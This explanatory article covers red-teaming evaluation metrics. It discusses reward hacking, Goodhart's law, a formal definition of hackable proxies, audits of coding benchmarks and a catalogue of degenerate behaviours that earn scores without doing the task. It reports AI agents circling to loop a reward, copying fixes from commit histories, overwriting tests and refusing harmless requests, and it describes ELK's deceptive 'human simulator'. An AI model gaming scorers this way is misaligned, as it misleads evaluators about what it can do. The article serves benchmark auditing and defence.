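# Red-teaming a metric: finding behaviours that score well without doing the task

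## Why a high score can come from the wrong behaviour

Red-teaming a metric means looking for behaviours that earn a high score without achieving what the score stands for, before anyone relies on that score. It applies to benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and to training objectives, which are the scores that training is designed to raise. The name comes from security, where a red team attacks its own side's defences to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

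In a much-cited case from 2016, the AI company OpenAI used a boat-racing game called CoastRunners to train an agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more of it. Most people who play the game try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon, turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it averaged about 20 percent more points than human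 players.

The game counted the targets correctly, and the learning algorithm raised the count, as its designers intended. Anyone who read only the benchmark table would have concluded that OpenAI had built an agent that raced better than a human.

### Metric, goal, scorer and degenerate behaviour

A *metric* is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number, which people use to evaluate or train a system. The *goal* is what those people want, and the metric only stands in for it. The *scorer* is the program, test suite or model that computes the metric. Much of the literature on agents calls it a verifier. A *degenerate behaviour* scores well on the metric but fails the goal, often by something as simple as doing nothing or repeating one answer. In the boat race, the goal was to finish fast, the metric was points, the scorer was the game's own counter, and the degenerate behaviour was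 circling.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns score through a flaw in the metric. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and the designers have to change what they reward. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a bug or an omission that lets the system skip the challenge, so the designers have to fix the environment. The boat is mostly an example of the first kind. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps on the way to the outcome, and says they changed which behaviour was optimal.

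The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Strathern. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing by the measure also selects for the mismatch, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal form, optimisation goes outside the range in which the correlation held. In the causal form, the measure never caused the goal, so raising it doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial form, someone with other aims games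 the measure. The boat looks like an extremal case, because points and progress probably go together among people who are trying to race, and such people don't do what the boat did in the lagoon.

### Three faults that need a different repair

A score can mislead for reasons other than degenerate behaviour, and an auditor who confuses the causes will fix the wrong thing. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, could mislead for several such reasons at once. A system passes a problem if its change to the code satisfies tests that it cannot see.

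Noise is the most obvious of these faults. The same system can get different results on different runs, and a test can fail on one operating system and pass on another, so a small gap between two scores may not reflect a real difference. Running the test more times in a fixed environment removes much of this noise. OpenAI ran its model o3 on each problem 64 times independently to find the problems it did not solve consistently, then had engineers review 138 of those problems.

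The audit, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports, turned up a scorer that rejects correct work. In 59.4 percent of the 138 problems, reviewers found material faults in the tests or the problem description. One suite imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a valid solution under any other name failed. This fault pushes scores down and punishes honest work. (The 138 were problems that o3 had trouble with, so the rate does not carry over to all 500.)

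Leaked test data raises scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. A recalled fix is still correct, and the scorer should accept it, but the score no longer measures skill on problems the model has not seen. Measuring that skill requires new problems. Leaks can also help a model pass over-strict tests, because a model that has seen a project's later history may know the unstated detail that a test requires. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible.

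Behaviour is degenerate when the scorer accepts it even though it fails the goal. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found over-strict tests but also some suites that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. An automated pipeline with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken for various reasons, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. The best pass rate at the time was 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. The pass rate does not show whether memory, luck or an incomplete fix produced them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that some models had also copied solutions from the projects'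 commit histories during the test. This is an exploit, a concrete way to score without doing the task, and removing leaked problems from the training data would not stop it.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem an exact form. They call the metric a proxy. A policy is a rule that fixes, for every situation, how likely the system is to take each action. Write P(x) for the total score that policy x earns on the proxy, on average, and G(x) for what it achieves on the goal. The proxy is *hackable* relative to the goal, over a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies a and b with

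P(b) > P(a) and G(b) < G(a).

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the score on the true goal. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy is unhackable. A switch that leaves either score unchanged does not make the proxy hackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1, while its value to the owner falls from 2 to 1. The proxy is therefore hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot follows a fixed list of rooms.

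That proviso matters a great deal. The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies with some volume to it, meaning that around at least one policy in the set every small adjustment of the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies is of this kind. Over such a set only two sorts of proxy are unhackable. One is a constant, which gives everything the same score. The other ranks all the policies in the set exactly as the goal ranks them. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant; the theorem exempts both.)

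An example with three policies shows why a high score can come from the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot picks a plan each morning, and an inspector gives it one point if the whole house is clean and zero otherwise. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Rooms cleaned per day (goal) | Inspector's points per day (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean two rooms | 2 | 0 |
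| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy is safe if the robot can only choose A, B or C. B and C earn the same points, but no switch among the three raises the points and lowers the number of clean rooms. If the robot can also mix its plans, moving from B to the coin flip raises the average points from 0 to 0.5 and cuts the average number of clean rooms from 2 to 1.5. The inspector's rule therefore ranks a robot that does the whole job on about half the days above one that does most of it every day. The same is true of any mixture of A and C that uses A on fewer than two-thirds of the days.

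A finer inspection reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If two clean rooms earn half a point, a robot that follows A on 60 percent of days and C on the rest collects 0.6 points for 1.8 rooms, while B collects 0.5 points for 2 rooms. These reversals disappear only when two rooms earn exactly two-thirds of a point, which makes the proxy the number of clean rooms divided by three, the same as the goal on another scale. Because the robot can mix A and C in any proportion, any difference between the proxy and the goal in B's value relative to A and C means that they rank B and some mixture in opposite orders.

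The general proof uses the same fact. A policy's average score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so scores change smoothly as the action probabilities change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem differently. At any policy, either some small adjustment raises one of the two scores and lowers the other, which is already a reversal, or the two scores increase in the same direction. If they increase in the same direction everywhere, they rank all policies in the same order.

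Restricting the set of policies changes the result. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite set, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement: the frequencies with which the policies take each action must not all lie on one line, meaning that the policies must differ in more than one respect. Some infinite sets also have such a proxy. If the robot may play A, or any mixture of B and C, the proxy can give every mixture zero points while A ranks highest under both the proxy and the goal.

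Allowing only policies that earn at least 0.9 points does not prevent reversals, in which the higher-scoring policy cleans fewer rooms. A robot that plays A on 90 percent of days and B on the rest averages 0.9 points and 2.9 rooms a day. One that plays A on 95 percent of days and C on the rest averages 0.95 points but only 2.85 rooms. The difference is a twentieth of a room a day, which few owners would mind.

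The example also shows how strict the definition is, as the paper acknowledges. The definition counts trivial reversals and behaviours that no training run is likely to reach, and the paper notes that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many situations and actions. To make the definition less strict, the paper suggests ignoring reversals that reduce performance on the goal by less than some threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a version of that idea for a neighbouring problem, errors in an agent's model of its surroundings.

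For an auditor, the theorem mostly rules out the unqualified claim that a metric cannot be gamed, which has no clear meaning until someone specifies the behaviours it covers. An auditor who tries twelve scripts and finds that none scores above 5 percent has learned only about those twelve scripts. A system with a new tool, such as access to a project's commit history, has behaviours that nobody tried. Narrowing the set of behaviours can give a real guarantee, but only for that set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, proves a proxy unhackable over a set of only two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired proxy and a reference policy.

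### Reading a score and training on it

An audit also depends on how strongly someone will optimise for the metric, because a rare exploit that an evaluator can ignore could ruin a training run. Suppose one attempt in a thousand happens to use an exploit that earns full marks. An evaluator who averages many attempts gets a score that is too high by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who generates a thousand attempts and keeps the best has a 63 percent chance of generating at least one exploit, and will keep it if every legitimate attempt scores lower. A training algorithm that reinforces high-scoring attempts can make the exploit more common with each round, until the system uses it in most attempts.

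The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proxy that tracks real quality early in training, until strong optimisation moves the system towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the scorer, where its scores are less reliable. Skalse and colleagues point to published training curves in which the proxy score and performance on the real goal rise together, then performance suddenly collapses while the proxy score keeps rising. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar reversal for reward models, though they used another model in place of human judgement.

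Optimising a metric harder does not always harm the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form holds depends on the gap between metric and goal, especially how often that gap is very large. If a few rare behaviours score far above their worth, hard optimisation is likely to end up selecting them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that optimising an imperfect proxy can improve outcomes when the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough but lead to disaster when the optimiser is sufficiently capable. A correlation between score and quality in past data is therefore weak evidence that the two will stay correlated under harder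 optimisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the practical lesson that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will guide.

Few metrics stay read-only for long. *Why machines will still not rule the world* lists the ways a public benchmark gets optimised even when nobody trains on its score directly: its items enter the training data, developers report the results that flatter them, and they tune systems towards the raters' tastes. An auditor does better to assume that a metric will face more optimisation pressure than its owners currently plan.

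### The order of work

1. State in a sentence or two what a high score should mean.
2. List the behaviours that could produce a high score without it.
3. Run the cheapest of them, such as a script that returns an empty answer, and record what they score.
4. Attack the scorer, whether it is a language model acting as judge, a reward function or a program.
5. Repair what fails, and check that honest work still passes.
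6. Add guardrail metrics, second measures that must not get worse by more than a stated margin.
7. Keep checking once the metric is in use, because agents have exploited scorers in real evaluations.

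## Listing the behaviours that could fake the score

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an AI agent can handle refunds, and builds a benchmark of 100 invented requests. Under the shop's policy, the agent should grant 60 and decline 40. The agent works through them one at a time, in random order. It can read the customer's message, look up orders, write a reply and enter refunds in the shop's database. At the end, the scorer looks up one order for each request. The agent earns a point if the database has a refund entry for that order and policy allows the refund, or if there is no entry and policy forbids it.

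The first step in red-teaming this metric is to write down the claim that a high score should support, such as "The agent applies the refund policy to each request and carries out the decision." "The agent is good at refunds" is too vague, because almost no behaviour clearly contradicts it.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split such a claim in two. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for benchmarks that test agents, meaning systems that take many steps and use tools. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can do the task if and only if it has the skill that the designers want to measure. It has *outcome validity* if the scorer reports success if and only if the agent did the task. When both hold, a pass is proof of skill. Degenerate behaviour gets in when an agent can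 do the task without the skill, or can pass without doing the task. (The opposite failures, impossible tasks and scorers that reject correct work, push scores down.)

The robotics benchmark LIBERO has a problem with task validity. Its designers meant a high score to require understanding written instructions, but Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, trained a small model that scores well and cannot read. It looks up each task by number, which works because the instructions come from a fixed public list. With separate training for each of LIBERO's four task suites, it came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of them. The model did complete the tasks, so the scoring was correct, but the score cannot show that a robot understood an instruction. The shortcut did not work on another benchmark, RoboCasa, where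 the same design scored 18.8 percent against a best result of 79.2. Jiang and colleagues add that capable robots also do well on LIBERO, so a high score is not evidence against a robot either.

The two kinds of validity are not always easy to separate. On τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, an agent that returns nothing passes the tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under outcome checks in another. Both readings make sense, depending on what the task is. If the task is to leave the database unchanged, the empty agent did it without any skill, and the tasks need to change. If the task is to recognise a forbidden request, the agent did not do it, and the scorer needs to change because it was wrong to pass the agent. A written claim about what the task requires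 settles which reading applies.

To use the checklist, an auditor picks the items that fit the way the benchmark grades, gives each one point or none, and writes a sentence of justification. Several items concern cheap ways of passing:

- Correct answers should be complicated enough that guessing rarely works.
- A scorer that searches a reply for the right answer should not pass a reply that lists every possible answer.
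- A scorer that compares states, such as the final contents of a database, should accept every state that a successful agent could produce. It should also check the parts that ought to have stayed the same.
- The correct state should be complicated enough that a trivial change rarely produces it.

The refund benchmark is vulnerable to these behaviours. A coin flip would score 50 on average, the scorer checks only one order, and in 40 cases the correct state is the one the agent started with.

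Trial runs can also reveal flaws. According to the checklist, if an agent keeps failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if it succeeds only on hard tasks, it may have found a shortcut. The checklist items come from a study of 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. Zhu and colleagues say that the list may not be exhaustive, so a benchmark that satisfies every item could still have a flaw that nobody had found by then.

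### What the scorer reads

The second step is to write down what information reaches the scorer. For each refund request, the scorer receives only whether one order has a refund entry. It gets no replies, no record of which orders the agent opened, no amounts, no entries for other orders and no sign of whether the agent crashed. Two behaviours that leave the same entries therefore get the same score. A reasoned refusal scores the same as a crash, and a refund issued after a careful check scores the same as one issued without checking. A quick way to find candidates is to take each thing the scorer doesn't receive and ask what an agent could do wrong there without lowering its score.

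Auditors should list these behaviours from the scoring code, because the documentation can be wrong. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search synthetic medical data for drug targets, includes a world with nothing to find. An agent that nominates no target there earns 15 points for restraint. According to the instructions, an episode that runs out of turns "scores nothing", but the scorer treats a missing submission as an empty one, so an agent that runs out of turns in this world also earns the 15 points. In six of the eight episodes that earned them, the agent had submitted nothing.

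It also helps to know which records the benchmark saves but does not score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that runs after scoring and uses step-by-step records to test whether an agent passed by doing the work. The check needs those records, the grading code and outputs that it can read offline, so a team that keeps only the final database cannot run it later.

### A catalogue of degenerate behaviours

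The third step is to go through known ways of faking a score and check, for each one, whether the metric has the property that lets it raise the score. Twelve are worth checking every time.

*Doing nothing* scores well when the metric counts an absence as a success. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, found this when testing an agent that translates code from Oracle's database system to PostgreSQL. One metric compared what the original and translated code printed, and treated two empty outputs as identical. The original printed nothing in 11 of the first 20 test units, so an empty translation scored higher than the agent.

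*Refusing everything* scores well when the metric covers harmful requests but not harmless ones. On *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test of safety, security and privacy, models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99 percent for safety but complied with only 78 to 84 percent of harmless borderline prompts. Across models, higher safety scores went with more needless refusals (a rank correlation of 0.84). By contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models both harmful and harmless instructions and found no significant correlation between violating safety rules and refusing harmless work. The paper concludes that the safer models did not achieve their safety by refusing indiscriminately. But the overall result doesn't rule out indiscriminate refusal by individual models. For example, gemini-2.5-flash had a relatively low violation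 rate and refused 46.3 percent of the harmless instructions.

*Stopping early* can raise the score when carrying on can lose more points than it gains. The public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator, multiplied the percentage of the route that a car completed by a penalty factor that shrank with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that a car could therefore score higher by ending a route early. Suppose a car commits one infraction in every tenth of the route, and each multiplies its score by 0.8. It gets 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7 points, if it finishes, but 40 × 0.8⁴, or about 16.4, if it stops after four-tenths. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a normalised score on long routes to avoid the problem. Version 2.1 of the leaderboard changed the penalty to encourage cars to finish, according to *Collision-Aware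 Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

*Giving a constant answer* scores well when one answer is right much more often than the others. Jiang and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that "yes" was right for 87 percent of the questions beginning "Do you see a" in an early benchmark of questions about images. A model could score 87 percent on those questions by always answering "yes", without looking at the image.

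*Following the base rate* is a slightly cleverer version that scores well when an easily read feature of a case predicts the answer. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) defines a trivial predictor as one that always gives the most common class or the average value, or follows a simple rule based on prior knowledge. The paper then measures a simple method by how much of the gap it closes between the trivial predictor's score and a deep-learning method's score. If the trivial predictor scores 87 percent and the deep-learning method 95, a method that scores 90 has closed only three-eighths of the gap.

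*Saying everything* scores well when the metric checks only whether the right answer appears somewhere in the output. *Copying the input* scores well when the metric rewards resemblance to the source text, or when a good output would repeat most of it. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) submitted untranslated text as its own translation. COMET-QE, a learned metric that uses no reference translation, gave it 0.126 on one dataset, against 0.114 for the reference translation. For summaries, copying the whole source raised the recall version of BERTScore from 0.266 to 0.332 but lowered the precision version, which penalises surplus text, from 0.181 to −0.177. In *Benchmarking Automated Clinical Language Simplification* (2020), leaving medical text unchanged beat the other baselines on standard translation metrics, although the task was to simplify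 it.

*Padding* and *flattering* raise the score when a judge, human or model, favours length or agreement. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) considers judges who oversee an AI agent more capable than themselves. If the judge ignores the agent's arguments and keeps its first opinion, the agent scores highest by arguing for what the judge already believes. The paper also describes a degenerate judge that believes everything the agent says. This judge would be very accurate, because current models are mostly truthful, but it would provide no oversight.

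*Satisfying the format only* earns a good score when the scorer checks the output's form but not what it does. Another metric that Grynets and colleagues tried counted a translation as successful if PostgreSQL accepted it. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the things it refers to exist, so about 78 percent of the positive verdicts were no evidence that the translation worked.

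*Looping* raises the score when an event earns points every time it happens and the agent can repeat it, as the racing boat did with its reappearing targets.

An agent can raise its score by skipping cases (*shrinking the denominator*) when the average covers only the cases it attempted. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) prevents this by replacing each missing prediction with an uninformative one, such as a random label or a confidence of 0.5, so skipping a case scores no better than guessing.

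*Altering what the scorer reads* works when the agent can write to the scorer's files. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could overwrite the tests on one coding benchmark.

### The builder–breaker method

A catalogue covers the familiar fakes. To find others, auditors can borrow a method from the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats research as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train a model, and a breaker describes a bad model that would do as well in training as a good one.

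Their example is a vault. An AI system guards a diamond, and part of it predicts what the vault's camera will show after any given plan. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that look good. Because a plan that fools the camera also looks good, the builder wants to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that uses what the predictor has worked out to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" One round goes like this:

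1. The builder proposes a training method, which is to train the reporter on cases so simple that people know the right answers.
2. The breaker proposes a setting in which the method might fail. Here, the predictor represents the world in different terms from the ones people use.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce, the *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's information into human terms.
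4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, the *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions.

If people are right about all the training cases, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. They differ when a plan fools the camera in a way people would miss. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it copies them.

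The builder next proposes having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator then supplies the training answers, since they know what they did. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it misses tricks that depend on physics no person understands.

This is a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, only that the training score gives no reason to expect the direct translator. They accept any consistent counterexample, however unlikely, because they want methods that work in the worst case. That rule is impractical for auditing an ordinary metric, because the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that a breaker could nearly always find a counterexample. Their other rule, that the failure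 must be unambiguous, is worth keeping. Under that rule, showing that the agent was a little curt with a customer would not count as breaking the refund benchmark.

### Predicted scores for the refund benchmark

To predict what each behaviour would score, we need one more invented detail. Suppose 50 of the 100 messages mention a fault in the product, and policy allows refunds for 45 of those but only 15 of the other 50.

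| Behaviour | Predicted score | What would separate it from honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | Whether each customer got a reply |
| Constant answer: grant everything | 60 | Separate scores for the 60 and the 40 |
| Refuse everything | 40 | Separate scores for the 60 and the 40 |
| Say everything: refund every order on each account | 60 | Entries for the other orders |
| Copy the input: refund whatever sum the customer claims | 60 | The amount, compared with the price paid |
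| Follow the base rate: grant if the message mentions a fault | 80 | Requests with the same wording but different orders |
| Pad or flatter: send a long, warm reply and no refund | 40 | Separate scores for the 60 and the 40 |
| Format only: enter a refund of zero for every request | 60 | The amount |
| Stop early: handle 50 requests correctly, then quit | 70 on average | Whether each customer got a reply |
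| Loop: refund each order several times | 60 | The number of entries per order |
| Shrink the denominator: grant ten obvious refunds, return an error for the rest | 50, or 100 percent if the scorer drops errors | The number of requests in the average |
| Alter what the scorer reads | 100 if the agent can edit the stored answers | A copy of the answers that the agent cannot reach |

An honest agent that decides three-quarters of the cases correctly scores 75, while the rule that looks for a fault in the message scores 80. Scoring the cases that should be granted separately from those that should be declined exposes an agent that always grants or always declines, because it gets zero on one group. This doesn't expose the fault rule, which gets 45 of the 60 and 35 of the 40, compared with 45 and 30 for an honest agent that is equally good at both.

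A log of the agent's actions would expose the rule by showing that it never opens an order. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that checks the sequence of an agent's steps and the arguments it passes to its tools, as well as the final state. The breaker can reply with an agent that opens every order and ignores it. The builder then needs 50 pairs of requests, with the same message attached to one order that qualifies for a refund and one that doesn't. A fixed rule that uses only the message gets exactly one request in each pair right, so it scores 50 out of 100. (Goyal and colleagues repaired the image benchmark in a similar way, with pairs of images.) The breaker's next candidate has to use the order, perhaps by checking only the date. The game can stop soon after that, because the easiest remaining fake already does a good part of the real task.

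### Which candidates to try first

Auditors need to rank the behaviours on a long list. They can do this by estimating how much effort each one takes to try, how much more it would score than honest work, and how easily a system or its developer would come across it.

Doing nothing and granting everything come first, because each takes a script of only a few lines. Neither beats the honest agent's 75, but they show how many of those points an agent could get without doing the task. For candidates that take more work, the likely gain and the ease of discovery matter more. The fault rule gains only 5 points over the honest agent, but a model in training would probably find it, since the word predicts the reward in most cases. Editing the stored answers gains 25 points, and belongs near the top of the list if the agent has write access to them and near the bottom otherwise. Mixtures should have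 their own entries too, because an agent that handles half the requests properly and ignores the rest gets 70, which is more than any constant answer gets.

The order of the list also depends on how people will use the score. A rare exploit can wait if they will only read the score, but it should move up if someone will train a model on the score.

The metric's designer should help write the list but not write it alone, because designers know what they meant the score to reward and may overlook what it actually rewards. Someone who has read only the scoring code is less likely to make that mistake, and an experienced refund clerk will know how people fake the job. In a variation on the vault example, Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The person planning an attack thinks of three, and an observer looking for signs of tampering thinks of three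 others.

People should write their lists of behaviours separately before they compare them. The overlap then gives a rough estimate of how many behaviours are missing. Suppose one person lists 9 behaviours, another lists 8, and 6 appear on both lists, so they have found 11 between them. The formula that ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two catches gives a total of 9 × 8 / 6 = 12, which leaves one behaviour missing. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every behaviour is equally easy to think of.

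The auditor should record a predicted score for each behaviour on the list before anyone runs it. If granting everything scores 48 when the auditor predicted 60, either the scorer has a bug or the auditor has misunderstood it, and the other predictions need to be rechecked.

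## Running trivial agents to find the floor score

After writing down the predictions, the auditor can run the easiest behaviours on the list. A *trivial agent* is a fixed script with no skill at the task, such as one that returns an empty answer. The *floor score* is the highest score any trivial agent has obtained so far. On the refund benchmark, a script that grants every request should score 60, so a reader learns very little from a new system's score of 65.

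### The procedure

1. Write one script for each behaviour, and connect it to the benchmark in the same place as a real agent.
2. Decide what floor would be acceptable, before seeing any results.
3. Run each script through the official scorer, without changes, and restore the environment between runs.
4. Save the result for every task as well as the average.
5. Run a known correct solution too, because faulty tasks can put the highest possible score, the ceiling, below 100 percent.

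If the do-nothing script gets zero, it is worth checking that the scorer ran. Some benchmarks discard a run that returns nothing and record it as an error, and a zero recorded this way is not evidence about the metric.

Scripts that choose at random need several runs. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing scores 25 on average, but a single run is typically off by four or five points, and the best of twenty runs would be about 33. The auditor should therefore average each script's runs, then take the highest average as the floor.

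The acceptable floor depends on the format and on what people will do with the score. Random guessing scores 25 percent on average on a four-option test, whereas a trivial agent should score almost nothing on a task that asks for a working program. Setting the limit in advance matters because people can explain away nearly any floor afterwards. For the refund benchmark, the shop might decide that no trivial agent may score within 20 points of the weakest system it would consider buying. If that system scores 75, the script that grants every refund breaks the rule, because its score of 60 is only 15 points lower.

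### What trivial agents scored on τ-bench

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench is the best-known case of a high floor. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns immediately without doing anything, and it passed 6.0 percent of the retail tasks and 38 percent of the airline tasks. Its airline score was higher than the published 35 percent for an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

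The scorer compares the final database with the correct one, and on some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for required text. The do-nothing agent passes the tasks that require neither a database change nor specific text in a reply, such as a request to cancel a non-refundable ticket.

A second script printed the entire database without changing it. It passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. The additional passes came from tasks where the required text, sometimes as short as "4", was in the database and so appeared in the printout.

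Repeating the test makes the scripts look better compared with less consistent agents. τ-bench's pass^k measure counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. An agent with a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each task scores 50 percent with one attempt and about 6 percent with four. The do-nothing agent still scores 38 percent because it does the same thing every time.

The checklist that Zhu and colleagues compiled includes an item on whether a benchmark reports the results of trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, got the point, for reporting how a search engine performs. That is a generous reading, since a search engine has some skill at finding answers.

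### Adjusting a score for the floor

An easy way to take the floor into account is to rescale the score:

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Rescaling sets the floor to 0 and the ceiling to 1. With a ceiling of 100 and the do-nothing agent as the floor, the GPT-4o agent gets (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −0.05. With the printing script as the floor, it gets (35 − 40) / (100 − 40), or about −0.08.

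The formula is the usual correction for guessing. If an agent knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time, its score will be s + (1 − s)c. Solving for s gives (score − c) / (1 − c). A score of 70 percent on a four-option test then means the agent knew 60 percent of the answers.

This derivation assumes that an agent falls back on the trivial behaviour whenever it doesn't know what to do. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions but not for τ-bench, where an agent that misreads the fare rules may well cancel the ticket and fail a task it would have passed by doing nothing.

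Splitting the tasks by whether a trivial agent passes them is more informative. The do-nothing agent passes 38 of every 100 airline tasks and fails the other 62. The following agents are invented, but each has the same total as the GPT-4o agent.

| Agent | Passes among the 38 | Passes among the 62 | Total | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines almost everything | 35 | 0 | 35 | −0.05 |
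| Does both jobs badly | 20 | 15 | 35 | −0.05 |
| Carries out every request it can | 0 | 35 | 35 | −0.05 |

The agent in the first row has shown no ability. The one in the last row completes 56 percent of the tasks that doing nothing fails, but it makes a mistake on every task where it should have left the database alone. The adjusted score does not distinguish the two agents, though the difference would matter to an airline buying one. Passing one of the 38 tasks is weak evidence of skill, while failing one usually means that the agent changed something it should not have.

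Deleting every task that some trivial agent passes is not always an option. On the refund benchmark, an agent that does nothing and an agent that grants every request together pass all 100 requests, so no tasks would remain. The shop has to score the two groups of requests separately instead.

The adjusted score also depends on which trivial agents the auditor thought of. An honest agent that scores 75 on the refund benchmark has an adjusted score of 0.375 if the floor is 60, the score for granting every refund. If the auditor also runs a script that grants a refund whenever the message mentions a fault, the floor rises to 80 and the adjusted score falls to −0.25. Anyone who publishes an adjusted score should therefore name the script that set the floor.

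Rescaling is still useful for comparing tasks whose metrics have different units. The gap-closing measure in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* is the same formula, and the paper applies it to 36 prediction tasks from science journals. A language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote an ordinary baseline for each task. The median baseline closed 95.5 percent of the gap, and on 12 tasks it equalled or beat the published deep-learning method. A method can thus score far above the trivial floor without doing anything that a routine program could not. (The averages leave out attempts that produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean from 85.7 to 79.6 percent and leaves the median unchanged.)

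### Replacing the model with a script

Agents usually run inside a *scaffold*, a fixed program that passes information between the model and its tools. If the scaffold makes the important decisions, every model will get about the same score, and so will a script with no model in it.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule-based script without a language model averaged 96.8 points on ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched the remaining pages and submitted the result, whichever model it was connected to.

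A different probe exposed a fault in the scorer. A submission with no records, but with tidy metadata and a well-kept log, scored 0.648 out of 1. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. The scorer checked whether each submission matched its own description but never compared the records with the true ones.

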